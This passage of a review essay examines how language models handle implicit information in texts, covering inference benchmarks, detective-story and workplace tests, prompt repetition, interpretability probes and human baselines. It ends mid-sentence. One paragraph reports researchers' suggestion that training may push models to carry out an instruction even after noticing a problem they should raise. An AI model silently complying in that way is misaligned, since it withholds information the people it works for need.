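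But consistency is lower than accuracy for almost any reader who makes mistakes. If Gemini had a 67.9 percent chance of getting each item right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *n* items about a story right would be 0.679^*n*, or 27 percent for 3.34 items. Its actual consistency was much higher, so its mistakes cluster in certain stories rather than falling at random.

The calculation is rough because the number of items varies by story, and averaging 0.679^*n* over different values of *n* gives a higher result than using the average *n*. However, this can't explain the difference. Each story has at least two items, and at most four original questions, which can be paired as question and clue in 4 × 3 = 12 ways. Independent errors would give the highest consistency if every story had either 2 or 12 items. To average 3.34, about 13 percent of stories would need 12, and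 the expected consistency would be

0.87 × 0.679² + 0.13 × 0.679¹² ≈ 40 percent.

Even this extreme and unlikely mix falls short of 42.8 percent.

A low consistency score means little by itself, as the human results on the original questions show. People's accuracy was 92.5 percent, but their majority answers were right on every question for only 76.5 percent of the stories. With 3.42 questions per story, independent errors would give 77 percent, so occasional mistakes are enough to explain the 16-point gap between people's accuracy and their consistency.

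A model's errors can cluster because items about the same story share most of their text and often the same clue or question. One difficult clue or faulty answer can therefore cause errors on several items. This clustering doesn't prove that Gemini reasons in a stable way. To measure that, researchers would have to give it the same item several times, or reword the story without changing the clue.

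### Looking harder at every sentence

If models just overlook clues, making them examine each sentence should help a lot. Cai and colleagues tried this with a three-step prompting method. The model first writes questions about what caused the events in each sentence and what might follow. For Nadia's story, it might ask what will happen to someone who goes out in the snow in canvas shoes. It then selects the questions that seem useful. Finally, it answers the original question with the selected questions added to the prompt.

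The full method improved accuracy for all ten models tested, but only by between 0.9 points (Llama 3.1 405B) and 5.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B). It helped more reliably than an ordinary instruction to reason step by step, which changed scores by between −1.8 and +2.6 points. However, GPT-4o, for example, still missed many clues after gaining 3 points.

Another experiment suggests that some apparent failures to notice a clue come from difficulty dealing with the question and the clue at once. Models did well when the task involved only one of the two. They did much worse when it involved both, even if the researchers stated the clue's information outright, and worse still when the clue remained implicit.

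### Detective stories with the question stated

Models can do well on scattered clues when they have the questions before they read the clues. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a tabletop detective game in which players visit locations and read a short text at each. Each case starts with an introduction and a few questions, such as who committed the crime. The player answers the questions after the introduction and again after every location, so the score reflects both whether and how early the player solves the case.

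The 11 cases average 2,900 words and have 37 questions in total. The game's maker doesn't publish the texts online, so contamination is unlikely. Answers are free text and can earn partial credit. Five computer science students, who could reread everything, provided the human baseline. The best player on each case earned double pay.

Over nine months of 2025, model scores rose from the bottom quarter of the human range to about the top 5 percent. The improvement was large, though "top 5 percent" is only an estimate because there were five players. About half of the improvement came gradually with newer models, and the rest with the switch to reasoning models. Models still did worse relative to people on the longer cases. When there was still little evidence, reasoning models generalized from it better than the students did.

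People who play a detective story also know that there are clues to find, so they expect a muddy boot or an unposted letter to matter. A model that has read thousands of mysteries can presumably do the same, but nothing signals that Nadia's canvas shoes are a clue.

### Problems the model has to raise itself

In many real tasks, the person giving the instruction doesn't know that there is a problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models that take images as well as text on tasks in which something was missing, ambiguous, contradictory or impossible. When a question asked about the problem directly, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 83.5 percent of the time. When o3 had to bring up the problem itself, its score fell to 31.5 percent.

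The drop shows that o3 could often recognize the problem, but it doesn't show that o3 had overlooked it. The researchers point out that training may also push models to comply with an instruction when they should object to it. A model could notice that an object is missing and still try to carry out the task, and a tester couldn't tell from the answer alone whether it had noticed.

In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 invented workplaces. Each has about 80 documents, such as emails and calendar entries, totalling around 108,000 tokens. The documents contain evidence of a problem that is holding up the user's work, such as a missed deadline, and this evidence is often spread over several of them. The model has to list the relevant documents, name the problem and choose the right one of about 25 actions. For instance, if a client's documentation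 is missing, the best action might be to remind the employee responsible, while the alternatives include complaining to management or rewriting the documents.

These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Reader | Finding the documents (F1) | Naming the problem | Choosing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65 | 42 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 43 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19 | 42 | 20 |
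| GPT-OSS-120B | 13 | 35 | 11 |
| People, on shortened texts | – | 71 | 67 |

Pasternak and colleagues describe the best result as 40 percent success, but the scores in the last two columns can include half marks. A score of 40 could therefore mean full marks on 40 percent of the cases, half marks on 80 percent, or a mix of the two.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the people didn't have to search for the relevant documents. Three people with degrees in maths or computer science did 25 cases each, reading only summaries of the relevant documents, about 1,000 tokens in all. Even so, one scored only 46 on naming the problem, while the other two scored 82 and 86. Nobody knows how people would do with all 80 documents and enough time.

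GPT-4.1 mini named the problem as well as GPT-5 did, even though it listed few of the right documents. Pasternak and colleagues think some models make up for a weak search by reasoning freely about what the problem could be. But even half marks require the right person, task and cause, which would be hard to guess. GPT-4.1 mini may have used documents it didn't list, much as GPT-4o used a sentence about Sadness and then left it out of its count.

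These tests don't remove the question entirely. A model that has to find "the problem" knows that there is one, and the list of actions hints at what kind. An employee whose 80 documents contain no problem would need to conclude that nothing is wrong, and a model that always finds a problem would fail at that.

### The same records with and without a question

A tester can measure how much a question helps by hiding a puzzle in a set of documents and giving a model the same documents with and without the question. The puzzle must have exactly one solution, or a model could give a reasonable answer that the tester marks wrong.

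Suppose Olga, Piet and Ruth each guarded a warehouse for one night, from Monday to Wednesday. A train ticket shows that Olga was away on Monday. Ruth mentions in a letter that she took over from Olga the next night. A receipt shows that a crate vanished on Tuesday. Only one of the six possible rotas fits both the ticket and the letter: Piet on Monday, Olga on Tuesday and Ruth on Wednesday. Olga was therefore on duty when the crate vanished.

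A program can prove that the solution is unique by adding the condition that the rota is *not* Piet, Olga, Ruth and showing that no other rota fits the clues. A SAT solver, which determines whether any combination of values satisfies a set of logical conditions, can do this for larger puzzles. The same program can check that each clue is necessary. Without the train ticket, Olga could have worked on Monday and Ruth on Tuesday. Without the letter, four rotas would be possible.

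In September 2026, researchers gave 25 models 600 sets of old letters, receipts and logbook notes with hidden puzzles of this kind. Some clues needed outside knowledge, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and some documents repeated a true but irrelevant fact. The models worked on matched versions of the same records, including one that stated the question and one that left it out. The main score was how often a model reached the right final decision when given only the documents.

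GPT-6 Astra reached the right decision without a question 80.1 percent of the time and GPT-6 Sol 75.0 percent, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so only 22.0 percent of the time. The best score for these decisions was 22 times the worst, while the best score for recovering the facts was only 1.6 times the worst. The model with the second-best score for facts came fourteenth for decisions. In the warehouse example, such a model might correctly work out all three nights but never connect Olga's shift with the missing crate.

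Most models did better when they were given the question. One did about equally well either way, and another did significantly better without it, so giving a model the question can apparently also hurt its performance.

These scores are less conclusive than the size of the differences suggests. There is no human baseline, and a person given a pile of old letters with no instructions might reasonably read them and do nothing. The records also differ from ordinary prose because many of their sentences exist to state a logical condition, such as that one crate mark always goes with one watch. Content filters stopped several models before they reached the puzzle, and counting those runs as failures would measure the filters rather than the models. Some published figures for separate difficulty levels also don't match the overall scores. The results are good evidence that a model can recover facts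 without acting on them, but weaker evidence of how far one model is ahead of another.

### Missed and unwarranted inferences

A model could avoid missing any clue by drawing every conclusion it could think of, but many of those conclusions would be wrong. Readers need a standard for how likely an inference must be before they accept it. A stricter standard reduces unwarranted inferences but increases missed ones, although better comprehension can reduce both.

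Most of the tests so far penalize only the first kind of mistake. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) looked at both kinds in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. They gave two 2024 models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, 30 very short passages. Half describe social situations, such as Jesse helping Skylar study despite having homework to do. The rest are shorter and more factual, such as "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing."

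The models first listed what each passage states or implies, and the prompt encouraged them to include as many inferences as possible. They then went back over their inferences and rejected those that seemed unsupported. People labelled the same statements as factual, deducible or wrong, and the researchers used the majority label. The reported percentages for Mistral correspond to these counts:

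| Passages | Statements | Rejected by Mistral, accepted by people | Accepted by Mistral, rejected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 71 | 13 | 2 |
| Factual | 203 | 24 | 16 |

Measured against human judgments, Mistral missed many more inferences about the social passages than it wrongly accepted. On the factual passages, the two kinds of mistake were closer in number. GPT-4o mini was also much stricter than people about the social passages, but not about the factual ones.

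People rejected more of the models' statements about factual passages than about social situations. The rejection rate was 14.9 percent versus 1.5 percent for GPT-4o mini, and 10.9 percent versus 7.0 percent for Mistral. De Santis and colleagues suggest that short factual passages offer less support for speculation. That makes sense, but 205 university students judged the social passages and 75 paid crowd workers judged the factual ones, so some of the difference may come from the people, as the researchers acknowledge.

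People's judgments also depended on how the researchers asked. People accepted 24 of the 30 statements that Mistral had rejected for the factual passages. But when they reviewed a sample of the rejections directly, they agreed, on average, with each one. Knowing that the model had rejected an inference may have made them doubt it, or they may have been willing to accept either decision in doubtful cases.

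Mistral's strictness probably also depends on the examples of inferences to keep and reject in its prompt. The human judgments are therefore more useful for identifying which kind of mistake a model makes in a given set-up than for ranking models as cautious or bold.

### Inferences that never came up

A model can also leave out an inference entirely. De Santis and colleagues asked people to add anything missing from the models' lists of statements. The median number of additions per passage ranged from 6 to 16, depending on the model and type of passage, while the lists themselves had a median of 5 to 12 statements. These totals probably combine the additions of everyone who read a given list, about 34 students or 12 crowd workers, so each person may have added about one statement or fewer.

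Between 1.6 and 12.5 percent of the additions matched something the model had rejected. Most of the others had never been on its list, so a looser standard would have recovered only a few of the additions. People often added what must have happened beforehand, what would happen next, or what someone was like. These are mostly gap-filling inferences, and as with the clue about Nadia's shoes, nothing in the passage prompts a reader to look for them.

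The models were especially likely to leave the order of events undecided. They answered that there was no clear relation for about a third of the pairs of events they considered. Among people, that was the majority answer for 6.7 percent of the pairs from social passages and for none from the factual ones. GPT-4 similarly avoided an inference when it answered "not specified" in the story test.

### Taking a report for a fact

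Models also made unwarranted inferences that people rejected. From the sentence about the sales associate, a model concluded that the girl steals, and it labelled this a fact rather than an inference. In another passage, Robin knows that Kai wants her to like an outfit and says that she loves it. A model concluded that she did, although she had a reason to say so whether or not it was true.

In both passages, the model treats a claim as fact and ignores the word that marks it as only a claim, "accused" in one and "said" in the other. Word overlap makes this error more likely, since "the girl steals" repeats most of the sentence's important content. A separate program that judges whether one text entails another made the same mistakes. It also took a man's expectation of cold weather on a trip to mean that the weather was cold.

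Sometimes such words have too much influence. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can track what characters believe. In a typical story, Tom puts his keys in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves them. The reader has to predict where Tom will look. The text can state that Tom thinks the keys are in the drawer, or leave the reader to infer it from what he saw.

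Leaving the belief implicit lowered the log-odds of a right answer by 1.11, which cut the odds to about a third of what they were. A model with a 90 percent chance of answering correctly when the story states the belief would have about a 75 percent chance when it doesn't. The effect was about the same for small and large models in this study, though other research found that it grows with model size.

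But stating the belief helped only when it was false. When the keys were still in the drawer and Tom was right, models did worse if the text included what he thought. A likely reason is that writers tend to use "thinks" when a character is mistaken and "knows" when the character is right, so models may read "thinks" as a sign of a mistake even when there isn't one. Such verbs affect people's answers in similar ways.

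## Experiments on the causes

A wrong answer doesn't show why a model failed. A model that overlooks Nadia's canvas shoes may have had too little practice with texts that leave things unsaid. It may have relied on its memory of typical winter trips, or read about the shoes before anything made them important. It may also have linked the shoes to the snow internally without using the link, or answered before it had reasoned enough. Researchers have tested all of these explanations, mostly by changing one factor and checking whether scores change.

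### Too little implicit text in training

If most of the text a model learned from states its facts outright, the model may have had little practice at inferring them. *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (Stramiglio, Schimmenti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether practice helps. The researchers had GPT-4o write two short biographies for each of 10,000 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One stated a chosen fact and the other implied it. The explicit biography of Vincent Rodriguez III calls him "a famous television actor", while the implicit one describes him "showcasing his talent in various television productions".

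When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for the chosen fact, it gave no usable answer for 14.6 percent of the implicit biographies and 1.3 percent of the explicit ones. They then fine-tuned three much smaller models, which means that they trained them further on examples of a single task. The task was to label each person as an actor, film actor, television actor, stage actor or film director. These are the percentages of right labels for implicit biographies, by type of training:

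| Model | Explicit only | Implicit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.1 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Phi-1.5 | 58.1 | 91.1 | 92.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the models scored between 20 and 30 percent. That figure means little, because guessing among five labels scores 20 percent and the models had not yet learned the task. The first two columns are more informative because they compare models that had learned it. Those trained on explicit biographies scored 19 to 33 points lower than those trained on implicit ones.

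Stramiglio and colleagues conclude that the difficulty may come mainly from a lack of exposure to implicit text, not from the design of the models. The results show that even a very small model can learn to label these biographies, but it is less clear that the models learned to make inferences. After training on both explicit and implicit biographies, all three models did slightly better on the implicit ones, which is odd if those require an extra step. GPT-4o wrote all the texts and may have reused a few phrases for each occupation. A model could then learn that "television productions" goes with "television actor", which is close to matching words. The labels also overlap, since every film actor is an actor, so the models partly learned which label Wikidata uses.

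A harder test would be to train a model on implied occupations and then ask about other kinds of implied facts. The paper mentions a man who attends church every Sunday and is therefore probably a Christian, and a woman who turned 20 on 15 June 2010 and must have been born on that day in 1990. If this training improved the answers to questions like these, the model would have learned something more general. The experiment also doesn't measure how much implicit text is in the original training data of large models, though novels alone presumably supply a great deal of it.

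### Memory against the passage

GPT-4o scored lowest on MRCEval's counterfactual questions, at 12 percent. The right answer to these questions follows a passage that contradicts known facts. Ma, Peng and colleagues counted the questions that six of the stronger models all got wrong, and the counterfactual questions had the highest share of any of the 13 skills.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16 percent and o1-mini 16.5 percent, little better than GPT-4o. All three were well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. To score below chance, a model must systematically choose a particular wrong answer, presumably the one that is true outside the passage.

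Ma, Peng and colleagues infer that the models relied on memory and also did not truly understand the text, but the second inference doesn't follow, because the prompt asked for the "most appropriate" option without saying whether to follow the passage or the facts. A model could understand a passage, recognize that it is false and choose the true answer for that reason. MRCEval's filter for hard questions may also have lowered GPT-4o's score more than other models' scores, because one of the three small models used in the filter was GPT-4o mini, which probably makes mistakes similar to GPT-4o's.

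Fair comparisons for counterfactual questions are also hard to find. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some earlier studies compared invented documents with a different set of factual ones, which may just have been easier. Others rewrote the passages, which can change the sentence structure or move the evidence. Suppose instead that two versions of a passage about the Eiffel Tower differ in a single word, so that the tower is in Paris in one and in Lyon in the other. The question is which city a person must visit to climb the tower. A model that answers "Paris" both times is probably using its memory. If it answers "Marseille" to the second version, it has made some other mistake.

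Newer models seem to have less trouble when they only have to write up the facts they are given. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models turned short lists of facts into prose. Some lists were true, some contained altered facts and some were about invented things. Kimi K3, the AI judge that agreed most closely with human annotators, rated the texts based on altered facts only 0.05 points lower than the true ones on a scale from 1 to 5. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, found a gap three to four times as large, which is still no more than 0.2 points.

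This doesn't overturn the MRCEval result. The facts were about Czech and Slovak subjects, which models are less likely to have memorized, so the altered facts had less to conflict with. Also, a model writing up a list isn't shown a true answer as a tempting option.

### Reading in one pass

In Nadia's story, the snow is mentioned after the canvas shoes. Since a model processes each token using only the earlier ones, it can't connect the two until it reaches the snow. A person can go back and reread the sentence about the shoes.

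Han, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Question Tokens Deserve More Attention*, tried to get GPT-4 to do something similar through the prompt. They used sets of maths word problems, in which a later condition often changes the meaning of an earlier one. These are the percentages of right answers on GSM8K, which has school arithmetic problems, and AQuA, which has algebra problems:

| Instruction in the prompt | GSM8K | AQuA |
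|---|---|---|
| None | 92.60 | 71.15 |
| Think step by step | 94.91 | 73.91 |
| Read the question again (with a second copy) | 94.84 | 74.31 |
| Read the question step by step | 95.37 | 75.11 |
| The same, and refer to the steps when answering | 95.90 | 75.49 |
| The same, and reread each sentence in light of later ones | 96.66 | 76.28 |

The order fits the idea that rereading helps. But on GSM8K, the best prompt solved only about 23 more of the 1,317 problems (1.75 points) than the ordinary instruction to think step by step. The best prompt also requires more written work, so some of the gain could come from extra reasoning about the problem.

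To isolate the effect of late information, Han and colleagues added corrections to the problems. In one, the statement that Carmen takes 15 minutes to finish a crossword is followed by "(Revise: 10 minutes)". Accuracy fell further with each correction. However, a correction also contradicts the text, and in this example it comes straight after the number it replaces, so the model hardly has to look back. Han and colleagues also report that GPT-4 does worse on longer questions, but in their own table its accuracy rises from 88.5 percent in the first length group to 95.5 percent in the fifth. All of this evidence comes from arithmetic and algebra problems, none of which requires finding a main idea or inferring an unstated motive.

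Giving the model the same prompt twice is a cleaner experiment, because the second copy adds no new instruction. Tokens in the second copy can draw on all of the first, so the model has already read about the snow when it reaches the shoes. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. With reasoning off, the repeated prompt did better in 47 of 70 tests and worse in none. With reasoning on, repetition made little or no difference. The researchers note that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, which may give them a similar benefit.

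*PARTREP* (2026) repeated only the least predictable tokens and kept most of the benefit across eight benchmarks, so the model doesn't need a complete second copy. The extra tokens may still help partly by giving the model more computation before it answers. But the order in which a model reads information clearly matters, at least when it answers without reasoning.

### Where people go back

*PARTREP* chooses which tokens to repeat by how unpredictable they are. The usual measure is surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability a language model gave the word before seeing it. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Psychologists have long argued that surprisal also explains where human readers slow down.

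Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". At first the hiker seems to have located a dog, but the word "was" rules that out, and the reader has to reinterpret "found". Adding "that" after "found" prevents the mistake, so the difference in eye movements between the two versions measures how much harder the mistake makes the sentence to read.

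The researchers also computed surprisal with 409 language models, many of them snapshots of the same model at different stages of training. From ordinary sentences, they estimated how much each bit of surprisal slows readers down. They then used that estimate to predict the effect of the misleading sentences. The table gives averages over three kinds of these sentences, with the largest effect that surprisal from any of the models predicted:

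| Effect of the misleading version | People | Largest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the key word before reading on | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| Frequency of looking back from the key word | +92% | +8% |
| Time until getting past the key word, after looking back | +313 ms | +29 ms |
| Time until getting past the next word, after looking back | +584 ms | +29 ms |

Surprisal explains the first row fairly well but the others hardly at all, and no plausible adjustment would change that. Even at a generous estimate of 12.4 milliseconds per bit, an extra 584 milliseconds would require a surprisal difference of 47 bits. The model behind that estimate gave no word in the misleading sentences or their matched versions a surprisal above 25 bits. Larger models with more training data predicted the effect less accurately.

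Timkey and colleagues suggest that readers go back to earlier words because their first reading has failed and they need to rebuild the sentence's structure. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) proposes that the difficulty depends on how much readers change their beliefs about the syntax, apart from the particular words. On either account, readers do something that word probabilities don't capture.

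This finding is about human reading difficulty. The models only supplied probabilities and answered no questions, so the study doesn't measure how well they understood the sentences. A model could interpret the sentence about the hiker correctly even though its surprisal is a poor predictor of how long a person spends rereading. To find out whether having no equivalent of looking back impairs models' comprehension, researchers would have to ask them about such sentences, for example whether the hiker had been searching for the dog.

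### Inside the model

Another possible cause is that models don't form anything like a situation model, or form one and don't use it. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for parts of models that respond to stories. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only some kinds of text. They selected the features most active on passages rated highly for narrative qualities, such as clear characters and a sequence of events.

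The researchers identified 2,529 features in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B, removed the contribution of these features, and tested the models again. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen features, ten times. In the first test, the models chose the coherent ending of a four-sentence story. CosmosQA has inference questions about unstated causes and effects in personal blog posts. OpenBookQA, the control, has science questions with a relevant fact supplied.

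| Model and test | Original score | Narrative features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, story endings | 82.7 | −11.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma, CosmosQA | 42.6 | −6.2 | −3.4 |
| Gemma, OpenBookQA | 69.4 | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Llama, story endings | 85.0 | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Llama, CosmosQA | 81.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama, OpenBookQA | 86.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Removing the narrative features hurt both models on stories and made almost no difference on science. The effect on story endings may partly reflect the scoring. That test took the ending with the higher probability per token as the model's choice, and removing these features makes narrative text harder to predict in general. The other two tests both used the probability of an option letter, so they are easier to compare with each other, and the effect there is smaller. On CosmosQA, removing the narrative features lowered Llama's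 score by 1.6 points more than removing random features did, or about 48 of 2,985 questions, and Llama still answered 79 percent correctly.

It is also uncertain what the features represent. Some clearly matter for telling a story. When the researchers removed the group most closely tied to characters and asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it wrote repair instructions instead. But the automatic descriptions of other features mention only things like punctuation and sentence endings. The drop in Llama's scores on story endings was clear only in English, with no reliable effect in Russian, Chinese or Hindi. If the features represented what happens in a story, the effect shouldn't depend so much on the language. In Gemma, however, scores fell in all four languages.

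Liu and colleagues warn that their interpretation involves circular reasoning, because it assumes that tests built on stories measure how models make sense of events. Removing the features also shows only that a working model uses them, which does not establish that an ordinary model fails because they are missing or weak. Strengthening the features and checking whether the model makes fewer mistakes would be a better test of the cause, but the researchers leave this kind of experiment for later work.

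*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models leave information unused. The researchers compared coherent stories with incoherent versions, such as one in which Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. A probe, a simple program trained to read a model's internal numbers, reliably identified the incoherent stories. But the models' own ratings of the stories did not separate the two kinds well, however the prompt was worded.

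The models detected a rainy day in the desert more readily than Mary's cheeseburger. General knowledge is enough to make rain in the desert seem wrong. The cheeseburger is wrong only because Mary is described as a vegetarian earlier in the story. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on typical facts about the world than on the meaning of the particular story. However, the probe result doesn't prove that the models represented the contradiction. "Cheeseburger" is an unexpected word after "vegetarian", and a probe might detect that even if the models had no representation of Mary's diet.

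### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models still showed the gap between probe and ratings in that study. Writing out steps has helped on other tests, such as one where DeepSeek's R1 beat the related model V3 at choosing the morals of fables. The evidence on stories and literary texts is mixed.

One task is to say whether a short story contains a plot hole. The stories come from Project Gutenberg, and a program used language models to insert the plot holes. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports scores of about 53 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model, and 63 percent for the reasoning model o3-mini. Guessing would score 50 percent, so a reader who knew 26 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would match o3-mini. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so the 10-point difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

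*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) compared prompts on the same models. The models had to fill a gap where one to three sentences had been cut from a text. GPT-4.1 mini rated the results from 1 to 5 for qualities such as coherence and consistency with the rest of the text. For the ten largest models, the average was 3.80 with a plain prompt and 3.82 with an instruction to reason step by step. Asking for the most likely explanation of the missing part, or for its causes and effects, also made almost no difference. Asking the models to consider alternative events lowered the average to 3.65, probably because it led them away from the story they were given.

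Three of the ten models had already learned to reason in training, so an instruction to reason might add little for them. Leaving them out raises the gain only from 0.02 to 0.03 points. The output limit, which was twice the length of the missing text, is a more serious problem. If that limit included the reasoning, the models had almost no room for it.

The scores are also imprecise, so differences of a few hundredths of a point are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models, had the highest average, 4.02, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B. When Hossain and colleagues had a second AI judge rate two models that reasoned step by step, it ranked them in the opposite order.

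The type of text made a larger difference. These are the percentages of completions with an average rating above 4, for gaps in the middle of a text:

| Source | Ordinary prompts | Reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence everyday stories | 67.0 | 72.6 |
| Stories written about photographs | 48.6 | 53.8 |
| News articles | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| Wikipedia | 60.5 | 57.3 |

Hossain and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps more when a reader can infer the missing part of a text than when the reader would have to know it already. For example, reasoning can't recover a witness's name from the rest of a news report. But the stories average five sentences and the articles more than thirty, so length could also explain the pattern. Each column also combines results from good and bad prompts, including the harmful request for alternative events.

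Newer and larger models don't all benefit from thinking either. *LitVISTA* (2026) tests how well models analyse the structure of literary texts. Thinking greatly improved GPT-5.1's overall results, although one part of its score fell. DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did worse or less consistently with thinking on. The researchers suspect that step-by-step reasoning favours narrow chains of cause and effect over the text's overall arrangement, including its pace and tension. That would especially hurt performance on main-idea questions, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

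Reasoning could also lead a model to reject a correct inference. If the bakery passage had a seventh sentence, "Some of the customers came back in July", most readers would infer that others stayed away. But the sentence would still be literally true if every customer had returned. A model that reasons at length may consider the ordinary reading and then reject it because the words don't guarantee it. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) sets out to test this idea. It predicts that thinking makes models take words like "some" and "or" more literally, while improving their grasp of implied meanings that depend on the situation. It also predicts that the wording of the question matters. If a model is asked whether the implied meaning is true, thinking should make it more likely to say no, as happened in an earlier comparison of one model with and without thinking, but if it is asked what the speaker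 meant, thinking may help with meanings that depend on the situation.

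## Whether the failures show a limit of learning from text

Training on implicit texts, a second reading and extra reasoning have each raised some scores, so some of the failures can evidently be fixed. Some researchers think other failures can't be, because a system that learns from text never learns what the words refer to. One argument for this view starts from models' wrong answers to questions that look trivial.

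### Forty questions about who did what to whom

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023; final journal version 2024), Dentella, Günther and colleagues gave seven models 40 yes/no questions about very short statements. One question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, given the statement "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". The answer is yes. Another is whether Molly was kissed, given "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly". The answer in the key is no. Each item names three or five people and uses common verbs, without pronouns or negation. The correct answer is yes for half of the questions.

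The question about Lucy only rewords a stated fact. The one about Molly is closer to an inference question, because the text never says that nobody kissed her. The reader has to assume that the text mentions every kiss.

The researchers asked each model every question six times, three with no limit on the length of the answer and three with an instruction to answer in one word. They tested six of the models in December 2023 and Gemini in February 2024. For the human baseline, 400 native English speakers answered 20 of the questions three times each. The researchers measured accuracy and stability, which is the share of questions on which all three answers agreed.

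GPT-4 was the most accurate model, at 83 percent. Llama 2 and Falcon got 66 percent, and Bard scored below chance. People got about 90 percent right. Stability ranged from 66 percent for Bard to 83 percent for Falcon, and people were more stable than the models as a group. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models perform at chance and lack a real understanding of language, possibly because they have no mechanism for combining grammar with meaning.

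"At chance" is an average over very different models and two different prompts. The paper reports its comparison in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where 0 stands for 50 percent. Converted back, its estimates for a typical question are:

| | Any length | One word |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 44% | 69% |
| People | 96% | 95% |

Telling the models to answer in one word raised their accuracy by about 25 points but made no real difference to people, who gave one-word answers anyway. According to Dentella and colleagues, the models' long replies often contained contradictory or irrelevant statements. In one example, John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, yet Gemini wrote that it was impossible to say whether anyone had read to Franck, partly because it was unknown what John was reading. This is a plain failure of comprehension, similar to GPT-4's "not specified" answers in the clinical story test.

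Leivada (2024), one of the researchers, concludes more broadly in the summary *Does your favorite Large Language Model really grasp what you ask it?* that intelligence and reasoning "cannot emerge as a side product of statistical inference". Leivada also writes that people performed at ceiling, although only 51 of the 400 got everything right. An experiment on seven models can show that those models failed, but the claim that reasoning "cannot" emerge this way needs further argument.

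### A fair human baseline

A group that includes the linguist Adele Goldberg repeated the test on people. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, had 120 people answer the same questions once each. Half of them saw the statement and the question together. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. The model scores in this table are for one-word answers, and those for GPT-4 and Falcon come from the original data:

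| Reader | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People, original study | 90% |
| People, with rereading | 85.2% |
| People, without rereading | 73.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon 180B | 76% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

Rakshit and colleagues think the score without rereading is the better baseline because, they argue, people usually take in language once, in order, and go back only when they have failed to understand. They regard scanning a statement for the answer to a question as problem-solving rather than comprehension.

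That is a reasonable description of speech, but it suits reading less well. Eye-movement recordings show that readers often look back when a sentence is difficult, and doing so is part of how they understand it. A person who can't remember which of five people kissed Andrew may have understood the statement a few seconds earlier. A model can still access the statement when it answers. A comparison of what people and models can get out of a text should therefore let people reread it, and by that standard GPT-4 did slightly worse than people. But the difference is too small to matter, because with 40 questions the Wilson interval for 81 percent runs from 66 to 90 percent, which includes both of the new human scores.

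The two groups who could reread also differed in accuracy, at 90 and 85.2 percent. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they say the original study counted in its accuracy. Dentella and colleagues say they left the checks out. Counting them wouldn't explain the difference anyway. If the checks made up 5 percent of the trials and everyone passed them, including them would raise 85.2 percent only to 85.9. People in the original study saw every question three times, so practice may have helped them.

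o1-mini and GPT-5 beat people under either condition. These models came out after the questions had appeared online, and the original researchers had also posted their data, so contamination is possible. Rakshit and colleagues took this risk seriously elsewhere in the paper, where they wrote new sentences for a test of grammar, but they reused the original 40 questions. Still, questions this simple are well within the reach of reasoning models, and memory is probably not needed to explain the result.

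The grammar test shows the risk of having no human baseline. Dentella and colleagues opened their paper with seven sentences that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 misjudged according to linguists' rules. One was "More people have been to Russia than I have", which is ungrammatical by those rules. When Rakshit and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate the same sentences, the average ratings conflicted with the rules on six of the seven.

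### Prompted answers and log probabilities

The reply also tested Llama 2 without asking it to write anything, by using its next-token probabilities to measure how likely it found each answer. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because these products are tiny, researchers add up logarithms instead:

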